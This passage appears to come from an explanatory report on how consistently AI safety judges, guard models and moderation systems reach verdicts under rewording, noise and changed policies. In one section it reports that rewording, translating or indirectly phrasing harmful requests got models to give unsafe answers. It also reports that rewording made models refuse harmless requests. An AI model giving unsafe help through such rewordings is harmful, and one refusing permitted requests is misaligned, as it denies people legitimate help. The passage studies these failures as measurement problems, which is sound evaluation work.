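A study's flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close calls it includes. One way to make results comparable is to report flips separately for clear and borderline cases. Pinneri and Louizos do this, but they group cases by the model's own confidence, which a developer can rescale without changing any verdict. They tried this with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a constant. (This adjusts the model's scores afterward and is separate from the temperature setting that controls how a model picks words.) With a constant of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, so the response is still labeled "safe" but moves from the confidently safe group into the ambiguous one. Every original and paraphrase kept its label after scaling. ShieldGemma's flip rate on ambiguous responses still fell from 50% to 3%, presumably because the group had filled with responses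 that were never likely to flip.

If a refund model returns only a verdict, the tester can run each request's original message ten or twenty times and group the requests by how often the model approves them.

### Training a guard to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to fix the problem by training each guard on sets of paraphrases, without any human labels. For each set they compute one target score $\hat p$, then adjust the model to reduce the average distance between its scores $p_i$ and the target:

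$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \hat p\right|$$

The choice of target matters because training pulls the scores of all the paraphrases toward it, whether it is right or wrong. Using the mean, the obvious choice, can let a minority of high scores override the majority. Suppose a guard scores five paraphrases of an insult at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where a score above 0.5 means safe. It rates three of them as unsafe, but the mean is 0.52, so the training teaches the guard to rate all five as safe.

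Training on the mean gave the lowest flip rates, and in the larger models it eliminated flips in the confidently safe group. But it did so mainly by pushing scores up, towards safe. After training, some of the guard models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe, so part of their consistency came from calling nearly everything safe. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses fell by about 1%.

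The remedy that worked better converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether a few lie far above or below the rest. If a few are unusually high, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.25, and the whole set is classified as unsafe. If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution. In the three larger models, this cut the average flip rate on confidently unsafe responses from about 50% to 10%. Accuracy also rose in five of the six models, including from 72.5% to 74.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, though ShieldGemma was still wrong on more than half of the responses.

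The benefit carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips fell among confidently unsafe responses in all six models but rose among confidently safe responses in three, for example from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite 8B. If confidently safe responses are as common as they seem, those three models may have flipped more often overall after training. Without the training, the guards flipped on 6% to 49% of confidently safe responses in these styles, which suggests that a high score shows consistency only for the kinds of rewording tested.

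### Typing errors can push verdicts one way

Customers are more likely to send typos. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and informal spelling to 3,822 passages and removed punctuation. Each passage answered a question about two people, such as which one lacked stamina, and four model judges decided whether it pointed to the first person, the second or neither. At the noise level that Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real messages, the judges changed the following shares of their verdicts.

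| Judge | Missing punctuation | Typos | All three kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma, the newest of the four models, was the most consistent, and Llama, the oldest, was the least. GPT-5.4's rate was about the same for every kind of noise, so part of it may be ordinary variation between repeated runs. The last column combines all three kinds of noise, which changed nearly half the words, so it probably overstates the problem for a typical customer.

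Ryu and colleagues' main finding is that, in three of the four judges, noise turned "neither" into an accusation against one person much more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. They suggest this is because a judge has to take in the whole passage to see that it accuses nobody, while one surviving fragment can be enough to suggest an accusation. They measured changes from each judge's own verdict on the clean text, so the results don't show which verdicts were correct.

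A tester should count changes from approve to deny separately from changes from deny to approve. If typos reverse 5% of refund decisions, with equal numbers in each direction, the overall approval rate stays the same, but if nearly all the reversals are from approve to deny, customers who make typos get fewer refunds.

### The same 370 requests in five forms

Zhou and colleagues wanted to find out whether a safety score based on one wording is a good measurement. They studied the decision to help with a request or refuse it, which rests more on a model's training than on a written policy. They prepared 370 harmful requests in five forms: a standard English wording, a paraphrase, two versions wholly or partly in another language, and an indirect phrasing. Five models received the same texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled their answers as safe or unsafe.

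Changing the form of the requests had little effect on the average results, but results for individual requests varied much more. Across the five models, the mean share of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every form. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's results on each new form with its results on the standard one. Only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and most of those differences were improvements.

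| Model | Unsafe in the standard form | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe in the standard form but unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

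An average can conceal this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate fell by about half in three of the four new forms, but 13% of the test requests were safe in the standard form and unsafe in at least one other.

To check for random variation between runs, Zhou and colleagues submitted the standard wording five times at temperature zero. None of the 370 requests produced a new unsafe answer, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their wording. So at that setting, random variation doesn't explain the new failures. But the check covered only GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect. It is also weak evidence about a service that runs at a higher temperature.

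Labelling errors are a more serious worry. When GPT-4o relabelled 250 of the answers, it disagreed with Claude on 4.8%, which is not much smaller than some of the rates in the last column. Testing five forms also gives the judge five chances to label a safe answer unsafe by mistake. However, the judge's labels matched a person's well on a separate sample, and about equally well in each language. Changes of meaning seem to matter less. Claude rated 82% of the indirect phrasings and over 90% of the other new forms as keeping the original intent, and leaving out the rest lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's "at least one form" rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

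Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test with 250 harmless requests, some of which superficially resemble harmful ones. Between 6% and 18% of them got an answer in the standard form but a refusal in another. Rewording therefore led the models to refuse some harmless requests as well as to answer some harmful ones. The two sets of rates can't be compared exactly because the harmful and harmless requests covered different topics.

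On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. These figures aren't a general guide to how many wordings are enough, because a sixth form might have exposed more failures.

### Irrelevant details, including who the person is

A message's content can also change in ways that should not affect the answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on a related subject before each question in six general tests of language models. For example, they added a remark about tourists at an ancient castle to an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that stayed the same with the extra sentence were more likely to be correct. On simple arithmetic, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher steadiness score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 92%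 of the time, compared with 86% for a score based on repeating the question unchanged. On school statistics questions, the steadiness score ranked the correct answer higher only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A shop could use the method to choose which refund requests a person should review, but would need to test it on refunds first.

Personal details are a more sensitive kind of irrelevant fact. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five model families 100 moral scenarios, once with little or no reasoning and once with the provider's thinking mode on. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases and ten sets of three versions that differed only in who the person was. (Hate speech tests that swap the group under attack use a similar design.)

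Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten paraphrase pairs. Thinking didn't improve this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 each went from ten to nine. The models gave inconsistent verdicts in one to three of the ten sets where the versions involved different people. Thinking reduced that number for three of the five models, including DeepSeek, which went from three to one.

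These samples are too small to rank the models. A model whose true rate of changing its verdict is one paraphrase pair in five would still score nine or ten out of ten about 38% of the time, and Madur puts the uncertainty at roughly 20 percentage points either way. A tester would need almost 400 pairs to measure a 10% flip rate to within three percentage points. Some verdict changes may also be noise, since repeating a scenario unchanged altered the verdict on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. The five thinking modes also used very different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

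Even the inconsistent sets aren't clear evidence of prejudice. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial", and found that about 5% of decisions changed. If each of two altered versions independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, about one in ten sets of three cases will be inconsistent. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash each had one inconsistent set in both modes.

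Some of Madur's details, such as age and criminal history, could also be relevant to a moral judgment. A written policy makes it easier to decide whether a detail is relevant. A rule about selling kitchen knives might well mention age, but the shop's refund rule doesn't, so a model that denies the kettle refund to an older customer has made a mistake.

### Changing a fact that decides the case

A model can fail in two ways when a fact in the case is changed. *DeltaLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, calls them inertia, when the model keeps its old answer although the correct one has changed, and over-flip, when it changes an answer that should have stayed the same. Rewording a case can reveal only over-flip, because the correct answer stays the same.

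*InsClaimBench* (2026) measures how often models' judgments of insurance claims change when they should and how often they stay the same when they should. It contains 3,405 pairs of claim files. Each pair has a base case and a version with a changed fact that reverses the answer to one rule, such as whether the customer disclosed something truthfully. Six models judged individual rules, given the claim file and the text of the one rule being judged. They also made three broader findings about each claim: whether the contract and claimant were eligible, what caused the loss, and whether the policy covered it. The table shows both rates.

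| Model | Rules: changed when required | Rules: stayed when required | Broader findings: changed when required | Broader findings: stayed when required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.8% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.5% | 92.9% | 61.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 94.3% | 60.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.9% | 94.0% | 59.7% | 88.8% |
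| Qwen3.5 27B | 69.7% | 97.4% | 51.8% | 93.8% |

Every model was more prone to inertia (keeping its answer when it should change) than to over-flip (changing its answer when it should not). On single rules, the models missed 15% to 30% of the required answer changes and made 3% to 7% of the possible unnecessary ones. Qwen3.5 27B was the worst at responding to relevant changes in a case, but it would look like the most consistent model in a test made only of irrelevant changes.

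Models did worse on the broader findings, getting 29% to 40% of the required updates wrong even when they had the base case right. This may be partly because they made these findings without the text of the individual rules, so the single-rule figures are a better guide to what a shop that puts its policy in the prompt can expect. Insurance claims are also more complicated than refunds, with about 23 rules per case, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files, and real ones would be messier.

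Four claims experts who reviewed a sample got 94% of the rules and 97% of the payment decisions right. The best model got 95% of the rules right, but no model scored above 80.2% on the payment decisions. The experts had the rules to hand throughout, so the comparison favors them. But even when a model had judged every changed rule correctly in both files and had the original payment right, it got the new payment wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs.

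*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 11,478 pairs built from Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, the facts of one version establish the charge, and the other version changes a single decisive condition so that they don't. For example, the defendant was fending off an attack or was too young to be responsible. A second test set removed facts instead. On 200 cases from one source, the small model Qwen3-8B upheld 63% of the charges after the decisive supporting facts were removed, and GLM-4-9B upheld 84%. Both rejected hardly any charges that the facts supported, so they were strongly biased towards guilt and not sensitive enough to missing facts.

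A method that reduces false guilty verdicts may just bias the model toward acquittal instead. One existing correction method cut GLM's false guilty rate to zero on cases with unsupported charges, but the model then also rejected 99.75% of the well-supported charges. Wang and colleagues therefore score both cases in each pair together, and credit a correction only if the model changes the unsupported guilty verdict and keeps the supported one.

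In the same study, ordinary training on the matched pairs brought both models to about 99% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. But on the cases with facts removed, the trained models upheld over 96% of the unsupported charges, more than before training. They had probably learned to recognize how a language model writes an exculpatory fact, rather than to check whether the facts supported the charge. A team that trains or tunes its model on one style of test pair needs to test it on a different style.

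Pairs like these are hard to write. A language model produced and checked the edits, then pairs of law students reviewed the 12,564 candidates. The students disagreed on 12% of them and discarded 9%. A common mistake was leaving a second act in the story that was enough to establish the charge by itself. The same mistake can occur in a refund test. Deleting the hospital stay doesn't change the outcome if the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago and qualifies for a refund anyway.

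### A score for holding firm and moving

Separate averages for the two kinds of test don't show whether a model passed both on the same case. Weng and colleagues found that safety judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a policy went from strict to lenient. When only the position of an exception moved, the share of verdicts that changed was 6 to 9 percentage points above the noise level. Suppose a refund model wrongly changes its verdict on 10% of paraphrases and fails to change it for 10% of decisive changes in the facts. It passed both tests on 90% of requests if the failures fall on the same requests, but on only 80% if they fall on different ones.

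A paired score settles this with the all-or-nothing rule that Gardner and colleagues use for contrast sets, applied here to a small group of messages. Let $x$ be the base request, $x_{\text{same}}$ a version with an irrelevant change, and $x_{\text{diff}}$ a version with a decisive one. If the policy requires verdict $y$ for the first two and $y'$ for the third, and $f$ is the model's verdict, the score for the group is

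$$S = \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(x_{\text{same}})=y]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(x_{\text{diff}})=y']$$

Each factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The tester averages $S$ over all the groups.

The refund limit provides a natural group. Under the firmer policy, the shop refunds unused goods within 14 days, or later if the customer could not come in sooner. The base message is "I bought a red kettle 14 days ago and haven't used it. Can I have my money back?" The second version makes the kettle blue and the third changes 14 to 15. The customer gives no reason for being late, so the correct verdicts are approve, approve and deny. (The manager should first confirm that the day of purchase counts as day zero.)

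| Model's behaviour | Red, day 14 | Blue, day 14 | Red, day 15 | Correct verdicts | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the limit | Approve | Approve | Deny | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Approves everything | Approve | Approve | Approve | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Denies everything | Deny | Deny | Deny | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Reacts to colour | Approve | Deny | Deny | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Reads the limit backwards | Deny | Deny | Approve | 0 of 3 | 0 |

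The model that approves everything would get 67% for accuracy and full marks for consistency. The last model keeps its verdict when the case is reworded and changes it when a deciding fact changes, but every verdict is wrong, so the score has to check whether the verdicts are correct. A model that chose its verdicts by coin toss would score 0.125 on average.

Every group should have the same number of messages, because the score becomes stricter as a group grows, just as the any-flip rate rises with more variants. Half the groups should start with a case where denial is correct and include a decisive change that makes approval correct. Otherwise, a model that leans towards denying will have an advantage. To see how much of the loss comes from noise, the tester can replace the blue-kettle message with a second run of the red-kettle message and recalculate the score. If the score doesn't improve,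 the change of colour didn't cause the loss.

It also matters that the decisive change crosses the limit by a single day. Suppose a model approves 100% of requests on day 5, 70% on day 14, 40% on day 15 and none on day 60, regardless of the kettle's colour. If runs are independent, its average paired score at the limit is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29. A group that compared day 5 with day 60 would give the same model a perfect 1, even though it refuses refunds to 30% of customers who ask on day 14, the last permitted day.

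## Conflicting verdicts in content moderation

The tests so far kept the model fixed and changed the case or the instructions. A platform also has to choose a system to judge its posts, and that choice can change the verdict on a post whose wording stays the same. (The choice of judge was also the largest source of variance in Messing's average safety scores.)

Many moderation systems give each post a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold:

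$$s_{m,r}(x, P) > t$$

Here $x$ is the post, $P$ is the policy, $m$ is the system, $r$ is how the platform accesses the system, such as through a web page or a programming interface, and $t$ is the threshold. Changing $P$, $m$, $r$ or $t$ can reverse the verdict. For example, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.63 for Mistral's in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. If both services gave a post a score of 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it.

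### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems. Two were services from OpenAI and Mistral that only classify text. Four were the general language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Google's Perspective API, an older service that scores how toxic a text is.

The test sentences came from a template. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hateful phrase, usually followed by an ending that encouraged hostility or harm. The groups included races, religions, occupations, political camps and animal rights activists, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, for a total of 958,500. (That total fits 54 hateful phrases, although the paper gives 55.) Positive and neutral sentences brought the set to more than 1.3 million.

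The instructions to the general models deliberately included no definition of hate speech, so that each model would apply its own. The study therefore compares the systems' default standards, not how well they apply a shared policy.

Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's service to 0.514 for Perspective. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
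|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Both groups appeared with the same phrases, so the last column shows how much each system's score changed when only the group's name changed. The name made almost no difference to the scores from Mistral's service and a large difference to those from OpenAI's. Averaged over all the systems, hatred based on sexual orientation scored 0.822, race 0.786, and education only 0.557.

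Each system scores posts on its own scale, so different scores don't necessarily mean different decisions about whether to remove a post. Every system except Perspective also returned a yes-or-no label, so Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each one switched from no to yes. The OpenAI and Mistral services each used one threshold for every group, while the general models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. Claude and GPT-4o labelled nearly every sentence with the worst slurs as hate speech, which put their estimated thresholds close to zero. Those estimates are shaky because there were so few "no" labels to help locate the switch.

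Fasching and Lelkes also found that some systems' scores were much more predictable than others'. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's service spanned only 0.014, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's. They describe the wider range as less consistent, but it could equally come from a system that makes finer distinctions. The sentences ranged from plain insults to explicit calls for violence, and a system that scored them all 0.95 would have a very narrow range because it did not distinguish between them. A tester would have to submit the same sentence twice, or a paraphrase of it, to find out whether OpenAI's service is erratic.

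Most systems gave harmless praise an average score below 0.02, but they disagreed about other positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. The systems also disagreed about sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slurs were anti-Black, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

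These templates can't show how often the systems would disagree about real posts. Real posts have a speaker, a thread and sometimes coded language, and most are probably much easier to judge than praise containing a slur. The huge number of test sentences doesn't solve this problem, since they all recombine the same few dozen phrases and endings. The sentences were also all in English, and Mistral Large often refused to score those containing slurs. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence about the models a platform would choose today.

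### The same model through two routes

A platform's staff might try out a model on its public web page and then connect their software to it through a programming interface, or API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two routes give the same results. In October 2025, the researchers sent 100 statements and questions on sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT with GPT-5, once through each route. They compared how "moderated" the answers were, meaning how far the model refused, hedged or held back information. The study did not test the models' verdicts on other people's posts.

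They concluded that the web versions were consistently more restrictive. The strength of the evidence depends on who was judging, as the table shows.

| Judge | Gemini: web answer more moderated | Gemini: API answer more moderated | ChatGPT: web answer more moderated | ChatGPT: API answer more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
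| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The human raters saw almost no difference between the web and API routes. Even GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 is weak evidence of one, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if both routes were equally strict. Only Claude's ratings showed a large gap, and they matched the humans' ratings on 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier that labelled each answer on its own produced the opposite pattern for Gemini, marking 78% of web answers and 89% of API answers as moderated.

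Some differences between single answers would have appeared even if Lipphardt and colleagues had used the same route, web or API, twice. Answer length is better evidence that the route matters, because measuring it doesn't require a judge. ChatGPT's answers were almost twice as long on the web as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. Longer answers aren't necessarily more or less strict, but the two routes probably use different hidden instructions or settings, so a platform should test a model through the route it will use.

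### Reclaimed slurs and the systems' own policies

Comparing two systems shows whether they disagree but not which one is wrong. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) instead audited systems against the systems' own written policies, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted groups sometimes reclaim such words by using them with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

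Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur does neither, so the model shouldn't flag it. But Llama Guard often flagged reclaimed slurs, and it assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to largely the same categories, nearly always hate.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and almost every derogatory use, so it was very consistent but did not distinguish the two. However, its developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, and its hate speech category has no definition, so its verdicts can't be shown to break its own rule. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can be both.

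The audit covered these three guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and four general models, with Perspective as a baseline. The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority labels, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. When the prompt did not define reclaimed and derogatory use, no system was more accurate than one that called every post reclaimed. Adding the definitions helped some models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse.

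The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models only the text and the slur. The same post can be friendly from one author and abusive from another, so this missing information may explain some of the disagreement. Chance and Chang also had to convert different kinds of output into one label. For instance, they counted any "unsafe" flag from Llama Guard as a verdict that the slur was derogatory. The audit is recent, but it tested older models, such as GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so it doesn't show how well the best current models handle reclaimed slurs.

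### How often human moderators disagree

Human moderators also disagree, even when they work under the same rules. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) identifies only two studies that measured this directly, both with moderators on the discussion site Reddit. Pairs of moderators reached different verdicts on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other, where kappa was 0.46. The moderators' verdicts differed from what had actually happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time.

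Moderators can disagree even when they have had the same training and follow the same guidelines. *BAN-PL* (2023) reports an average kappa of 0.59 among such moderators at the Polish site Wykop.pl. They labelled texts without the context they normally see, which may have lowered the figure. Normally, five moderators vote on each reported post, so one unusual judgment rarely decides the outcome.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million real approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. They call a case disputed if different moderators took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and nearly half of the actions in disputed cases were in ones that involved a bot, often one that removed comments containing certain keywords. One bot deleted a comment because its author had jokingly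 called himself a "europoor". A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a crude filter and may not disagree with anyone about the rule. But the 13.5% probably misses many real disagreements, because a case that only one moderator reviewed can't count as disputed.

Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models the comments and each community's rules. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on comments where human moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51 on those where they had. Guessing would score about 0.5. The cases that moderators disagree on are therefore hard for models too. But 0.61 is a poor score for undisputed cases, perhaps because the models didn't see the rest of the conversation.

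These figures don't show whether people or models are more consistent overall. Fasching and Lelkes measured gaps in scores, which can't be compared with rates of conflicting verdicts, and the low kappas for reclaimed slurs come from unusually difficult posts.

### When a conflicting verdict is an error

If the policy settles a case, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, describes such a case in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). An Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture had posted pictures of words used as insults against effeminate men. Users reported the post three times and its author appealed twice, so five moderators reviewed it. According to the Board, all five were fluent in Arabic. The first kept the post, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth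 removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. The policy had an exception that covered the post, and the Board called the removal a clear error.

With two votes to keep the post and three to remove it, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of reviewers (60%) disagreed. The post and the policy stayed the same, so this disagreement is the human equivalent of repeat-run noise. The Board mostly hears cases in which something may have gone wrong, so the 60% figure can't be used to estimate disagreement on typical posts.

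Near-duplicates can get different verdicts too. Meta removed two Instagram posts in which a Swedish user condemned violence against women. It later decided that the first removal was a mistake but stood by the second, and the Oversight Board overturned both. Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'* reports that the Board also criticised Meta for not labelling every copy of the same manipulated media, in a case about an audio recording said to feature two politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan. Some inconsistencies arise because, when Meta applies a Board decision to other posts, its software can miss copies that have been slightly altered but look the same to a person.

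Sometimes the reviewer doesn't see the whole case. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* concerns a poem that an Instagram user spread over eight images, only one of which the moderators saw. Someone who had read the whole poem might well have reached a different verdict, but better policy wording wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### When the policies differ or the rule is unclear

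Two systems can disagree without either making a mistake if they follow different policies. OpenAI's definition of hate, as Chance and Chang quote it, lists religion among the protected characteristics but not political opinion. So OpenAI's service may be following the policy when it gives lower scores to attacks on "woke people" than to attacks on Christians. Similarly, praise of Klan members doesn't attack a protected group, but a platform that bans praise of extremist organisations would want to remove it.

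Standards also vary within a single site. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that 16% of the Reddit communities it studied removed more than 90% of comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. One community may therefore remove a comment about moderators that another would keep. These standards count as different policies only if the communities have written them down. If the written rule is only "be civil", a moderator who removes every comment containing "mod" is arguably misapplying it.

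Other disputes are about what a single rule means. In December 2021, a Facebook page posted a cartoon that showed ethnic Serbs as rats without calling them rats. About 40 moderators, all Croatian speakers, found no violation. The Oversight Board suggests that they had consistently read the rule as covering only explicit comparisons. According to the Board, Meta eventually removed the post because it broke the spirit of the rule, though not the letter, and the Board agreed with the removal. The moderators were highly consistent, but their agreement didn't settle what the rule meant. The case also shows a drawback of the rules platforms write for frontline reviewers, which *CoPE* (2025) describes as black-and-white codes meant to leave as little as possible to personal judgment. A reviewer who follows such a code may have no way to act on an insult that is obvious but unstated.

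A platform can give its reviewers a different rule from the one it publishes. In the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment*, a woman in Brazil filmed a man holding his clothed genitals on a bus and posted the video as a warning. Meta's public policy prohibits secretly taken sexual images if the aim is to mock, sexualize or identify the person. Under its internal guidance, videos of public masturbation were violations even when they condemned the behaviour. Reviewers therefore had to remove the video, although the Board found it didn't break the public rule. A model given only the public policy might have kept the video, and a tester who used the reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers would have marked the model wrong.

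To tell these explanations apart, a tester can first give both systems the same written policy. If the disagreement disappears, it came from their different default standards. If it remains, several people who know the policy can judge the case separately. If these people agree with each other, the system that differs from them has probably made an error. If they disagree, the rule is probably unclear. The first step only works for systems that read a policy from the prompt, which some guard models, such as WildGuard, don't do.

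### Disagreement between systems and within one

Two moderation systems can each give the same verdict on a post across every run and paraphrase, yet disagree with each other every time. Similarly, two models can each give consistent but different answers about the hospital stay.

The subtraction used earlier for wordings also works here. Suppose system A removes a post with probability $p_A$ over repeated runs and paraphrases, and system B removes it with probability $p_B$. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the pairwise disagreement within each system, so that $D_A = 2p_A(1-p_A)$. The chance that a verdict from A differs from a verdict from B is

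$$D_{AB} = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = \frac{D_A + D_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

The first term on the right is inconsistency within the systems, and the second comes from the difference between them. A comparison that runs each system only once per post can't separate the two.

A platform can have both problems if it uses more than one system, or if it replaces one with another. Suppose system A removes a post 90% of the time and system B removes it 20% of the time. Then $D_A$ is 0.18 and $D_B$ is 0.32, which average 0.25. Adding the squared difference between the removal rates, 0.49, gives 0.74, so the two systems disagree 74% of the time. If the platform sends half its posts to each system at random, two users who publish this same post will get different verdicts about half the time.

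Sending every post to System A would cut that figure to 18%, and sending every post to System B would cut it to 32%. System A gives the lower figure, but when the policy allows a post, A will wrongly remove it nine times out of ten.

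## Rewriting the rule to reduce disagreement

When verdicts are inconsistent because the rule is unclear, as with "good reason" in the shop's original policy, the shop can rewrite the rule. Unlike harmless rewording, such a rewrite is meant to rule out some readings that the old text allowed.

He and colleagues rewrote rules for chatbots to reduce disagreement. Disagreement over one rule, measured as entropy, fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Some of that drop may have come from making the rules easier to satisfy.

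### The same judges under 56 rules

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude was a list of short principles for choosing the better of two responses. He et al. turned 56 of these principles into rules for a single response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether ChatGPT's response complied with each rule.

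He et al. measured disagreement by the entropy of the five judges' verdicts, which is 0.72 if one judge dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers first had the judges apply all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. The judges disagreed most often on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", at 94% of the time, compared with 21% for a rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

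A single dissenting judge out of five is enough to count as a disagreement, so the judges were less divided than 94% suggests. But the same five models judged the same kind of everyday conversation under both rules, so the gap between 94% and 21% is good evidence that the rule itself affects how often they disagree.

The 94% is likely because most of the conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one judge may decide that the response fails to "clearly recognize" equality because it never mentions it, while another may decide that a polite answer is enough. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether the rule applies to responses on other subjects, and one extra sentence in the rule could settle that.

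*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's 2026 constitution replaced this concise list of rules with a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. The findings about short rules may not apply to a document like that, but a refund policy is still more like the old list.

### Telling the judges how to read

The first remedy that He and colleagues tested was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule, without changing the rule itself. They adapted 12 methods of interpretation from American law. Under the "narrow" method, judges use the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore the drafter's purpose. Under the "broad" method, they follow the purpose, even where that means departing from the text. The other ten are more specific, such as "negative implication", where judges treat anything missing from a list as left out on purpose, and "surplus meaning",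 where they assume that every word adds something.

The method of interpretation can determine whether a customer gets a refund. Under the shop's firmer policy, a late customer gets a refund if they "could not come in sooner". Suppose a customer stayed at home with a sick child. A narrow reader might deny the refund because the customer could have brought the child along. A broad reader would probably approve it.

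He and colleagues tested the methods on the five rules that had divided the judges most. The table gives the average entropy with no method, with the best of the 12 methods, and with the worst.

| The response must… | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
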